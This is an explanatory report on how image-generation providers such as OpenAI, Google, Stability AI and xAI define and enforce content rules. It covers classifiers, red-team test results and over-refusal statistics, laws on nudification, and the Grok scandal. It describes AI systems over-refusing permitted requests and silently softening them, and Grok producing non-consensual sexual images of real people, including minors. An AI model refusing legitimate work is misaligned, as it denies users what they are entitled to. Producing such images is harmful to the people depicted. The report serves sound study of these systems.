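Suppose the man who wanted a stranger's winter coat replaced with a bikini sends her photograph to ChatGPT. In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes four stages for a request like this:

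1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it seems to break them.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text and the uploaded photograph.
3. The image model makes the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model checks the finished picture before the man sees it.

OpenAI also analyses the text and the photograph together to look for malicious edits. In this example, neither is suspicious alone, because the photograph shows a woman in a coat, and a swimwear shop might well ask for a bikini on one of its own models. Even the combination doesn't prove that the woman hasn't consented, but it gives the software more evidence.

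The final check is for pictures that contain prohibited content the user didn't ask for. For example, someone who requests a crowded beach in the south of France might get a few topless sunbathers.

The image model can also enforce rules while it draws. ChatGPT Images 2.0 had a "thinking" mode, which reasoned about a request before making the picture. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The man might then get a picture of the woman in a summer dress and might not know whether the software had applied a rule or misinterpreted his request.

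OpenAI has extra checks for the most serious content. In 2025, it used Thorn's software to compare every uploaded picture with known child sexual abuse material. It reported confirmed matches to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, and banned the user. Matching relies on somebody having already judged the original picture, so it can't recognise new material. OpenAI therefore used a classifier as well. To catch people seeking help with biological weapons, OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to check conversations afterwards, and it sometimes suspends accounts.

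### From a rule to a cut-off

A company that wants to build a classifier to enforce a rule against erotic pictures first has to write instructions for raters, the people who label example pictures as acceptable or prohibited. The instructions must settle questions that the rule leaves open, such as whether a dancer in a tight leotard is erotic, and this can change what is prohibited before the company trains any software. For example, the company might tell raters to label a picture erotic if the pose or framing draws attention to the breasts, buttocks or crotch. That would allow most pictures of dancers, but it might also allow a distant view of a couple having sex on a beach.

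The raters then label thousands of pictures, and the classifier learns from the labels. What it classifies as "erotic" depends on which pictures the company collected as well as on the instructions. If most of the leotards in the collection come from pornography, the classifier will probably treat a leotard as a sign of erotic content, even if the instructions allow sportswear.

For each new picture, the classifier produces a score, say between 0 and 1. The score reflects how much the picture resembles the ones that raters labelled erotic, more than how erotic it is. A photograph of a dancer under dim red light could score higher than a crude cartoon of a sex act if the collection contained few cartoons.

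Finally, the company has to choose the cut-off, the score above which the software blocks a picture. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests break the rule. With a cut-off of 0.8, the filter might catch 70 of the 100 and block 50 harmless requests. With a cut-off of 0.5, it might catch 90 but block 300 harmless requests. Of the 390 requests blocked at the lower cut-off, 300 are harmless, although the filter correctly allows 97% of harmless requests. When few requests break a rule, even a fairly accurate filter can block more harmless requests than prohibited ones.

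Blocking a request that the provider's own rules allow is called over-refusal. A provider can reduce it by raising the cut-off, but then more prohibited pictures get through. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

A cautious setting can restrict legitimate use. The classifier that OpenAI used in 2025 to look for children in uploaded photographs labelled only about 78% of the 919 photorealistic adults in OpenAI's test as adults. A 25-year-old woman with a youthful face might therefore have been treated as a child and been unable to change the background of her own photograph. Requiring stronger evidence before labelling someone a child would have helped her, but the classifier would then have missed more real children. OpenAI's caution is understandable when the aim is to protect children, but the same setting would be much harder to defend for a filter that looks for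 gore.

Some rules are much easier to turn into software than others. In 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. If the user names the artist, the software only has to check whether that person is alive. The rule is harder to enforce when the user describes the artist's brushwork and favourite subjects without giving a name.

OpenAI's safety reasoning model differs somewhat from the classifier in the leotard example. OpenAI describes the 2025 version as trained to reason about content policies, so it can take into account what a rule says and why a user might want a picture. This should help with rules that depend on context, such as the one on hateful symbols. But OpenAI still has to write a policy the model can apply and test whether the model applies it correctly.

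For example, a bioweapons expert examined pictures from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, such as infographics, and found that a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI's existing biological safety policy was for text, and a rule about written instructions doesn't settle how to treat a diagram with hardly any words. OpenAI then wrote a version of the policy for images and tested the safety reasoning model on 772 pictures.

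### Google's categories for developers

When one of Google Cloud's image filters blocks something, the developer can look up the code it returns, but the person using the app sees only what the developer chooses to pass on. Apart from those for celebrities, Google Cloud lists these categories:

| Category | What the filter detects | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Content that is sexual in nature | Prompt and picture |
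| Violence | Violence-related content | Prompt and picture |
| Hate | Hate-related topics or content | Prompt and picture |
| Child | Children, where the developer's settings or permissions don't allow them | Prompt and picture |
| People/Face | A person or face, where the developer's settings don't allow one | Picture |
| Dangerous content | Potentially dangerous content | Prompt |
| Toxic | Toxic topics or content | Prompt |
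| Vulgar | Vulgar topics or content | Prompt |
| Personal information | Details such as card numbers and home addresses | Prompt |
| Prohibited content | Prohibited content | Prompt and picture |
| Other | Miscellaneous safety issues | Prompt and picture |

These descriptions tell developers a little more than ordinary users learn. "Prohibited content" is described only as detecting prohibited content. "Sexual" covers anything sexual in nature, which is broader than Google's general policy ban on content made for pornography or sexual gratification. A leaflet on contraception fits the filter's description because it is about sex, but it doesn't break the policy. Whether the filter would block it depends on the cut-off, which the list doesn't give. Two codes for sexual pictures have the same description, so a developer who receives one can't tell how it differs from the other.

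Two of the categories depend on the developer as well as on Google. For example, the developer of a desktop wallpaper app might choose settings that exclude people. A user who asked for a farmer in a wheat field would then get no picture, even though Google does not prohibit images of farmers, and she could not find the reason in Google's published policies.

Google also checks text more broadly than images. The "Vulgar" filter applies only to text, so a user who swears in a prompt for a cat picture could be refused the picture even if the image itself would be acceptable. The filter for dangerous content also checks only the prompt. If a harmless-sounding prompt produced a dangerous diagram, Google would have to catch the diagram under another category, such as "Prohibited content" or "Other".

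The codes don't cover every refusal, either. The image model may decline a request before any filter blocks it, usually with a written reply that it can't make unsafe images. Google Cloud then returns the status "STOP", the same status it returns for an answer that finished normally. A developer who counts only the filter codes will therefore underestimate how often users get no image.

### Blocking a picture or drawing a safer one

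A provider can stop a prohibited picture by showing nothing, or its model can draw something harmless instead. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 show how different these approaches are. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce prohibited pictures and ran them in the ordinary "instant" mode. It then ran them in thinking mode more than once, because the first run produced too few prohibited pictures to measure the filters properly. A separate model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

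| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, flagged by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Flagged by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Flagged by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the model often drew the prohibited pictures that prompts asked for, but the filters caught nearly all of them. In thinking mode, it drew far fewer prohibited pictures, but the filters missed a larger share of them. The prompts that still worked in thinking mode had already got past the model's own caution, which probably explains why the prompt check had trouble detecting them too. In either mode, about 99% of attempts produced a harmless picture or one that the filters would have stopped.

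The table also suggests that OpenAI could do without much of its prompt check. In instant mode, this check caught only 60 prohibited pictures that the image check missed. It may still be worth having because it avoids generating pictures that users will never see. But because it examines only text, it may also refuse requests that would have produced harmless pictures, and this test wasn't designed to detect those refusals.

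Judging each picture ten times reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help much if the policy is unclear. If OpenAI hasn't settled whether a bikini makes a picture "intimate", the model could give the same wrong answer ten times.

OpenAI broke down the results by subject for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September. These are OpenAI's figures for the main version, Sunburst:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
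|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
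| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

OpenAI blocked almost nine in ten sexual prompts, whereas nine in ten political prompts produced a picture that OpenAI considered safe. Political requests may be easier to make harmless. If someone asks for a picture of a candidate stuffing a ballot box, the model can draw an ordinary polling station, but no obvious harmless picture would still be recognisable as an answer to a request for a sex scene. OpenAI's political rules may also be narrower, so that more of the pictures count as safe. We can't tell from these figures whether one or both explanations are right.

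The "Blocked" column counts every prompt that ended with no picture, not only those where OpenAI saw a prohibited picture and stopped it. Some of the blocked prompts might have produced something acceptable, so the 89.1% for sexual prompts is evidence of a strict filter, but not necessarily of an accurate one.

The smallest percentages are also based on very few pictures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the smallest number that fits its results for sexual prompts is 193. With 193 prompts, 0.52% would be one picture, and the 2.07% that OpenAI reports for the older ChatGPT Images 2.0 would be four. The results for extremism would fit a set of just 39 prompts, and with a set that small, a model with a true failure rate of about 7% could still get a perfect score. OpenAI warns that the differing sample sizes affect precision, and it found no statistically significant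 difference between the old and new models in how often a prohibited picture reached the user.

The September test covers one fixed set of difficult prompts, graded by software that may make mistakes. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users see prohibited pictures, because they seldom write prompts like these. OpenAI has also updated the system since the test, releasing Images 2.6 on 4 November.

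Other companies' models also differ in whether they block a request or soften it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5, from ByteDance. They used three sets of prompts: openly harmful requests in eight categories, requests disguised to get past safeguards, and requests based on an AI governance standard. The scores are the percentage of results that were safe:

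| Prompts | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 60.00% | 47.94% |
| Disguised | 54.00% | 19.67% |
| Based on a governance standard | 65.59% | 57.53% |

The web version of the study, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, gives lower scores for the openly harmful prompts, 52% and 40%, but ranks the models in the same order. It suggests that the gap between the models arises because Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a harmful prompt and draw a milder picture, whereas Seedream either blocks the request or, if its filters fail, draws something very unpleasant. That would fit Seedream's poor score on disguised prompts, because if a model relies mainly on a filter, little else stops a user who gets past the filter.

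These scores don't measure how well either company enforces its own rules, because the test uses its own categories. One category is disturbing content, but Google's general policy has no rule against gore, so a bloody picture that the policy allows could still count against Nano Banana Pro. The openly harmful prompts also don't measure over-refusal, since a model that refused all of them would score as perfectly safe.

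Drawing a milder picture is usually better for an honest user than refusing, because she at least gets something, but it can also mislead her. If the designer of the Somme exhibition asks for a wounded soldier and gets one with a neat bandage, she may think the model is bad at drawing wounds. If the model refused, she would at least know that she needs another tool.

### The cost of extra caution

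OpenAI published figures on over-refusal in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o instead of relying on a separate DALL·E model. The chat model could refuse a request before it reached the image tool. If it did not, filters checked the prompt and the finished picture. OpenAI measured the filters alone, and then the filters together with the chat model's refusals.

OpenAI ran this comparison on three sets of tests. The first was an automatic test built from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards. The second used thousands of similar conversations that OpenAI generated with software. The third used text prompts meant to reflect real use across OpenAI's safety categories. A safety score of 1 means that no output broke the rules, and an over-refusal score of 1 means that the system did not refuse any acceptable request.

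| Test set | Safety: filters alone | Safety: with chat refusals | Avoiding over-refusal: filters alone | Avoiding over-refusal: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Software-written conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

In the human testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals reduced the rate of prohibited outputs from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate of over-refusal, where the system refuses acceptable requests, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

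Whether this is a good trade-off depends on what the 16 outputs were. Most users would probably accept the extra refusals if the outputs were sexual pictures of real people, but the trade-off looks poor if they were slightly too bloody battle scenes. An overall score can't settle this because it counts every prohibited picture as equally bad.

OpenAI also gave separate results for some subjects. These are from the human testers' conversations, with the chat model's refusals switched on:

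| Subject | Prohibited outputs | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful content | 4.8% | 20.5% |

OpenAI's written rules at the time were more permissive about violence than about sex. Yet the system refused acceptable requests about violence, abuse and hate almost twice as often as acceptable requests related to erotic content. Without the chat model's refusals, the two rates were nearly the same, at 8.3% and 8.8%. So most of the difference came from the chat model, which seems to have been more cautious about violence or hate than the rules required. Because violence, abuse and hate were grouped together, the results don't show which of them led to the extra refusals.

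A permissive rule may be harder to enforce than a strict one. If a company bans all erotic pictures, its software only has to recognise erotic pictures. If it allows violence in art but not in propaganda, the software has to recognise violence and also tell art from propaganda, which it will sometimes get wrong.

The 14.4% comes from human testers who were trying to get past the safeguards. Even their acceptable requests were probably close to what the rules prohibit, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would be wrongly refused. The system wrongly refused only 0.7% of the prompts meant to reflect real use, but those prompts included no uploaded pictures, so that figure doesn't cover harmless edits to, say, a holiday photograph.

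Even a low error rate affects many people. At OpenAI's volume of four billion pictures a week, one wrongful refusal for every thousand pictures would mean four million wrongful refusals a week.

The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include a score for over-refusal. OpenAI reports that Sunburst blocked slightly fewer of the difficult prompts than the previous model, 21.9% compared with 23.1%, so the company doesn't seem to have made it safer simply by blocking more. But all of those prompts were attempts to get prohibited pictures, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT has become more or less likely to refuse a legitimate request, such as one for a nurse's diagram.

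### Refusals from the user's side

A developer's complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, titled *API Issue*, illustrates over-refusal. The developer describes unwanted blocks by the image model gpt-image-2, even on the less restrictive "low" setting. One of the prompts asks for a surreal television show in which two goth women in leotards and platform boots lead an aerobics class. An error message in the post lists the category as "sexual" and the stage as "output", so the filter acted on a finished picture. According to the post's title, ChatGPT always succeeds where the developer's own program fails.

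This is one person's account, and the blocked pictures may have been more sexually suggestive than the prompts. If the account is right, OpenAI was enforcing two definitions of sexual content under one usage policy, and it applied the stricter definition to developers who had chosen the looser setting. This developer could at least see from the error message which category to dispute.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied 14 American online tools that generate text, images or both, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly. They collected 51 pages of rules and support information in late 2024, and three researchers sorted the contents by theme. The documents for most of the tools explained what was prohibited, how violations were detected and what happened to offenders, but they usually said much less about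 how the checks worked in practice or how a user could appeal. The rules were also scattered, as only five of the 14 tools had a separate usage policy and nine had some of their moderation rules on help pages.

Gao and colleagues then read Reddit discussions about six of the tools, focusing on people who used them for creative work. The posts included many examples of filters stopping malicious requests, but also many complaints about blocks that users thought unjustified and about companies that neither explained their decisions nor offered a way to challenge them. Some users said this limited what they could create.

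People are much more likely to post about a refusal than about a successful request, so the study can't show how common over-refusal is. Some complaints may also be wrong, since a user can sincerely believe a request was harmless when it broke a rule. But the complaint about explanations doesn't depend on who was right, because a user who did break a rule still needs to know which one if she is to follow it next time.

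Companies' own counts of refusals show how often a filter blocked requests, but not what the users intended. Before the 2024 election, ChatGPT denied more than 250,000 requests for images of American political campaigns, according to a figure cited by Gao and colleagues. The figure doesn't separate people who wanted to deceive voters from people who wanted a cartoon.

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2024 audit, compared companies' published guidelines with their models' responses to prompts about people. It also found over-blocking, as with DALL·E 3's picture of a Franco official. OpenAI has since replaced both the model and its filters, so the audit is now mainly useful as history. Its method would still be worth repeating, because it starts with requests that the written rules appear to allow, while OpenAI's 2026 tests start with requests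 that the rules forbid.

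## What drives providers to different rules

Companies seldom explain why they prohibit one image and allow another. Midjourney's chief executive gave a reason for blocking images of Xi Jinping, and Adobe has published reasons for its rules on gore and nudity. Otherwise, we mostly have to infer motives from what a company changed, when, and what else was happening at the time.

Providers' rules may differ partly because of the laws where they operate. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's 2024 survey, 19 were based in the United States and the rest in Canada, China, France, Germany, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. He thought their legal jurisdictions helped explain some of the differences between their policies, and the Chinese bans on subverting the state are the clearest example. But he also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney banned political campaigning while Google and Meta did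 not. All five have their headquarters in California, so local law can't explain that difference.

### Three laws on intimate images

Nudification tools use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Several recent laws address such pictures, and their definitions differ almost as much as the companies' do.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery", an intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer couldn't distinguish from a real one. If the person is an adult, publishing the picture is a crime only if the person didn't consent, the publisher intended or caused harm, and the picture isn't a matter of public concern. Websites that host users' content must remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

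The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It applies mainly to companies, which may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material, or if people could foreseeably use it that way and it lacks adequate safeguards. Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover, as Kitson reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

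Minnesota's law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on 1 August 2026, but a court has since put it on hold. It bars companies from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person and bars anyone from advertising a service that does so.

| | Take It Down Act | EU ban | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the picture shows | Genitals, pubic area, anus, female nipples or sexual conduct | The same, plus exposed buttocks and breasts | An "intimate part" that the original didn't show |
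| Realism | A reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture | The person's face, voice or body looks credible | A reasonable person would believe the body part is hers |
| Consent | Makes publication lawful | Makes the picture lawful, if explicit | No exception |
| Main target | People who publish | Companies that supply the tool | Companies that supply the tool |

The Take It Down Act borrows its definition from another statute, so the American list of body parts comes from a law firm's summary, Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025). Minnesota's definition comes from its criminal code, where "intimate parts" include the groin, the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast.

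These details matter when a man asks for a stranger's winter coat to be replaced with a bikini. The Take It Down Act wouldn't cover the resulting picture, because it would show nothing on the Act's list, and the Act wouldn't apply unless he published it. The recitals explaining the EU ban exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so the picture would fall outside the ban unless the bikini bared the buttocks. Minnesota's law may well cover the edit, because the bikini would expose inner thighs that the coat had covered.

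The realism tests also differ. Suppose he asks for a lifelike picture of the woman riding a dragon naked. No reasonable viewer would take the whole picture for a real photograph, so it probably isn't a digital forgery under American law. The EU considers only whether the person looks credible, so the dragon makes no difference there.

Both the US federal law and the EU law would allow an adult performer to generate a nude portrait of herself. But Minnesota's law has no exception for consent, so a company that let her do this with its tool could face a penalty. The Minnesota law exempts tools that depend on the user's own technical or artistic skill, which presumably protects the makers of ordinary photo-editing software.

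### What the laws explain

All three laws protect identifiable people, and none prohibits pornography of an invented adult. SpaceXSI's policy makes nearly the same distinction, while Google, Midjourney and Adobe ban more pornography than these laws require. Midjourney also bans pictures of blood, which no law requires. The law seems to set a minimum that all the providers meet in their written policies, and many of their differences are in what they prohibit beyond it.

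Stability AI's policy of July 2025 shows the influence of a law more clearly than any of the other policies. It prohibits "violations of AI laws" and gives eight examples, including social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's traits, and inferring emotions at work. These closely follow the list of practices that the EU's AI Act bans. Stability AI, a British company, doesn't name the Act but very likely took the list from it. The policy took effect two days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, although that may be a coincidence. Klyman notes that the Act requires developers of such models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators.

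The evidence about Black Forest Labs is weaker. The company requires "verified, documented, and informed" consent, which resembles the EU's requirement of "informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The EU also expects companies that offer tools for intimate images to collect proof of consent. Black Forest Labs is German and last revised its policy eight days after the EU amendment entered into force. These facts suggest that the amendment influenced the policy, but the company may have required such consent for its own reasons or before the amendment existed.

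A law can also change a policy without anyone editing it. Most policies have a general ban on illegal content, and Klyman points out that this makes them more malleable because the laws may change. As soon as the EU ban began to apply, such clauses could become stricter for users in Europe.

Laws may have less effect on companies whose business depends on breaking them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. The article appeared one day into the ban, so it is too early to call the law a failure. But a company like Adobe, with offices in Europe and a large turnover at risk, has much more reason to comply quickly than an anonymous website.

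### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts free speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and covers too much. The federal Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, his main reason was that xAI had waited about three months after the law was passed before suing. He also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question.

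On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). So neither court has explained whether a state may ban these tools, and other providers can learn little from the hold about what they will eventually have to do.

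Because xAI's own policy prohibits nudified pictures, the case isn't simply about whether they are acceptable. The company told the appeals court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against them. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes Judge Frank's statement that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

Liability for a filter's failures may matter more to a provider. Suppose a company's filter stops 9,990 of 10,000 attempts to undress someone. In the EU, the company could argue that its safeguards were adequate. The Minnesota Legislature set a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use and included no defence for companies that tried hard to prevent it. The ten failures could therefore cost up to $5 million, unless a court decides that a company doesn't "allow" what it tries to prevent. That risk gives a company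 a strong reason to set its filter very cautiously, which would also block more swimwear advertisements and anatomy diagrams. This is a prediction from the law's wording, as nobody has yet measured its effect on a filter.

### How a company releases its model

A company that runs its own image model can enforce a vague rule by adjusting its filters, but if it releases the weights, it loses that option once somebody has downloaded them.

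Stability AI nevertheless applies its policy to people who run its models on their own computers. A novelist who generates an explicit love scene at home for her own amusement breaks the ban on sexually explicit content, but the downloaded file doesn't send Stability AI any report of it. Even if the company found out, its policy's penalty is to suspend or end her access to its products and services, and she already has the model.

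The policy had more effect on a business that depends on Stability AI's permission. Civitai is a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Two days before the new policy took effect, it published Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), which attributed the following changes to the ban on explicit content:

- It withdrew Stability AI's affected models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, from its own image generator.
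- It withdrew 563 models and add-ons derived from them from the generator too, but left them available to download.
- It began removing fewer than 6,000 sexual or otherwise mature pictures made with any of these models, and barred new ones.

This is good evidence that a licence can change what an intermediary does without any court enforcing it. It is weaker evidence that the policy changed what people make. According to Civitai, people had used the 563 derived models very little in its generator. The policy did not affect two older and very popular model families, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so users could still make explicit pictures with those on the same site. They could also download the newer derived models and use them privately.

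Black Forest Labs has no general ban on pornography or gore. Instead, its licence requires whoever builds a product with the model to filter or review pictures. A developer of an adult fiction app could comply with that licence by filtering for unlawful content, but Stability AI's policy would prohibit the app.

Since these two companies release their models in much the same way, the form of release can't explain how strict a definition is. Policies also varied among the 12 developers in Klyman's survey that openly released their main models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute prohibited only a few uses, such as harming minors, while Stability AI listed more than 45. A developer may see little point in writing detailed rules that it can't enforce, or it may write more of them because the licence is its only means of control. Klyman adds that developers also use these policies to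 shield themselves from liability for misuse.

The EU ban could reduce the difference between hosted and open models, or make open ones harder to release. It applies to a system that people can foreseeably misuse "without requiring significant technical modification". A user can often remove a separate filter from an open model by changing a line or two of code, which is hardly a significant modification. The EU does consider how a company releases its system when judging how the company should respond to misuse. It mentions open-source releases as an example, but doesn't explain how much allowance they get.

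It suggests data cleaning as one safeguard, which is harder to undo because it affects what the model has learned. A company could remove nude pictures from the training data so that the model draws naked bodies badly. This would make the model less useful for creating fake nudes of a colleague, but also for drawing an art student's Venus or a nurse's diagram of a breast. The enforced definition would then exclude the student's and nurse's pictures even if the written policy allowed them.

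### Customers and intermediaries

Adobe sells its software to advertising agencies, film studios and marketing departments. It promotes its image generator as safe for commercial use and protects some business customers against copyright claims over the pictures. Its rules suit these customers fairly well. An advertising agency rarely needs pornography and wouldn't want it to appear on an employee's screen by accident. A studio may well need blood for a film poster, and Adobe allows gore that doesn't glorify violence. Customers' needs are only a plausible explanation for these rules, since Adobe didn't mention what businesses want when it gave reasons for its similar rules on published content.

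Large customers may not have to follow the published rules. Klyman observed that companies can negotiate their own contracts with a developer, which may then allow them uses that its public policy prohibits. For example, a hospital group might get permission to generate explicit surgical pictures, while a nurse working alone would have to follow the standard rules. Such contracts could give regulators and the public the wrong impression of how people use a model. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions for partners show that such arrangements exist, but not how common they are.

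Investors also have some influence. Investors, staff and advisers objected to OpenAI's adult mode before the company shelved it, though news reports don't show how much the investors' objections mattered compared with the others.

Payment companies can force changes more directly, because a website that can't accept cards loses most of its income. In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and told users it was under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor dropped it the next month anyway, because the site still allowed explicit AI-generated pictures. Most of that material was probably legal. The processor only had to end a contract, whereas a government that wanted to ban the material would have had to pass a law and defend it in court, as Minnesota is doing.

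Civitai had already lost one essential supplier over adult content when it responded to Stability AI, so it had good reason not to provoke another. That this motivated its response is a guess, because its notice mentions only the need to comply with the policy.

App stores have similar power over any provider with a phone app. Apple's rules for developers ban overtly sexual or pornographic material, including in apps for adults. In January 2026, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores because of the sexual images that Grok was producing. The risk of removal plausibly affects what providers allow, but the rewritten Grok policy doesn't mention app stores, and their influence is hard to separate from everything else that happened to Grok that month.

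### Public pressure and the Grok episode

In late 2025, the social network X added Grok's image editor to its service. Users could have Grok alter a picture from a stranger's post, then publish the result on the same site. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) draws this account from Virginia's lawsuit against the company.

By early January, people were using the editor to undress women and children in large numbers. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 in total. Some of these may not have shown real people, and "suggestive" is a looser term than any in the laws above, so the figure isn't a count of victims. It does show how quickly an editor built into a social network can produce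 such pictures.

Governments responded within days:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Both restored access within about a month, after the company promised more safeguards.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation and then ordered the company to stop, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) recounts.
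- A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January. Among other things, they wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*.

X first limited some of its image features to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could make abusive pictures but didn't change which pictures Grok would make. In mid-January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It also blocked users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. Elon Musk added that Grok could still show imaginary adults topless, a standard he based on film ratings, and that this would vary with local law.

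Restricting pictures by region doesn't always protect the person pictured, because the block depends on where the requester is. If the man with the bikini request lives in a country that allows such pictures, the restriction doesn't stop him, even if the woman lives in a country whose law bans them.

The timing makes it very likely that the scandal caused these restrictions. Its effect on the written policy is harder to establish. This table compares the xAI policy of January 2025 with the SpaceXSI policy of August 2026, leaving out lines that have little to do with images:

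| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General freedom | Use the service "as you see fit", within limits | "As you see fit" deleted |
| Activities covered | Illegal | Illegal, harmful or abusive |
| Undressing real people | Not mentioned | Banned, with other changes that put a real person in an intimate or sexual context |
| Pornographic likenesses | Banned in a separate line | Banned as an example of violating privacy |
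| Reputation | No defaming | Also no depicting a person in a defamatory manner or "false light" |
| Impersonation | Not mentioned | Deceptive impersonation banned |
| Children | No sexualising or exploiting them | No change in substance |
| Violence | No promoting critical harm to human life | Adds pro-terrorist activities and animal cruelty |
| Misleading pictures | No misleading people about the nature and source of images | General duty to be open about using AI; no forging evidence or removing watermarks |
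| Safeguards | No circumventing them | Also names jailbreaking and adversarial prompting |
| Local law | Follow the rules of a regulated industry or region | No content that is illegal in "the relevant jurisdiction" |
| Selling pictures | Not mentioned | No websites that sell pictures breaking the rules |

The scandal is the most natural explanation for the line about undressing, because the line describes exactly what users did to people on X. The lines about jailbreaking and local law also fit what happened in January. But neither version gives reasons for its wording or shows when the provider made each change in the 19 months between them. Other changes, such as new bans on scraping data and training rival models, look like ordinary efforts to protect the business.

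Some of the people Grok undressed in pictures were minors, but the rule on children hardly changed. It didn't need to, because it already covered those pictures. The failure was in enforcement, and better wording wouldn't have prevented it. The old wording on adults, however, did leave room for argument.

Public pressure is also hard to separate from law, because the scandal influenced the laws. Minnesota has said it passed its ban to fight the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok's image tool generate. The EU explains its own ban by pointing to the widespread use of systems that make intimate images without consent. By August 2026, xAI faced angry users, dozens of attorneys general, a new state law and a forthcoming EU ban, and any of these might explain the line about undressing.

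The scandal seems to have changed other companies' written rules much less. OpenAI's clause on non-consensual intimate content stayed the same, and ConductAtlas's records show no change to Midjourney's guidelines. Both companies may have thought their rules already covered such pictures. Companies may also write their most specific rules about their own embarrassments, as OpenAI did with likenesses in Sora.

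### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and two companies that previously used the xAI name. No court has ruled on the claims. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports one of the more serious allegations, that Grok had a mode designed to produce nudity.

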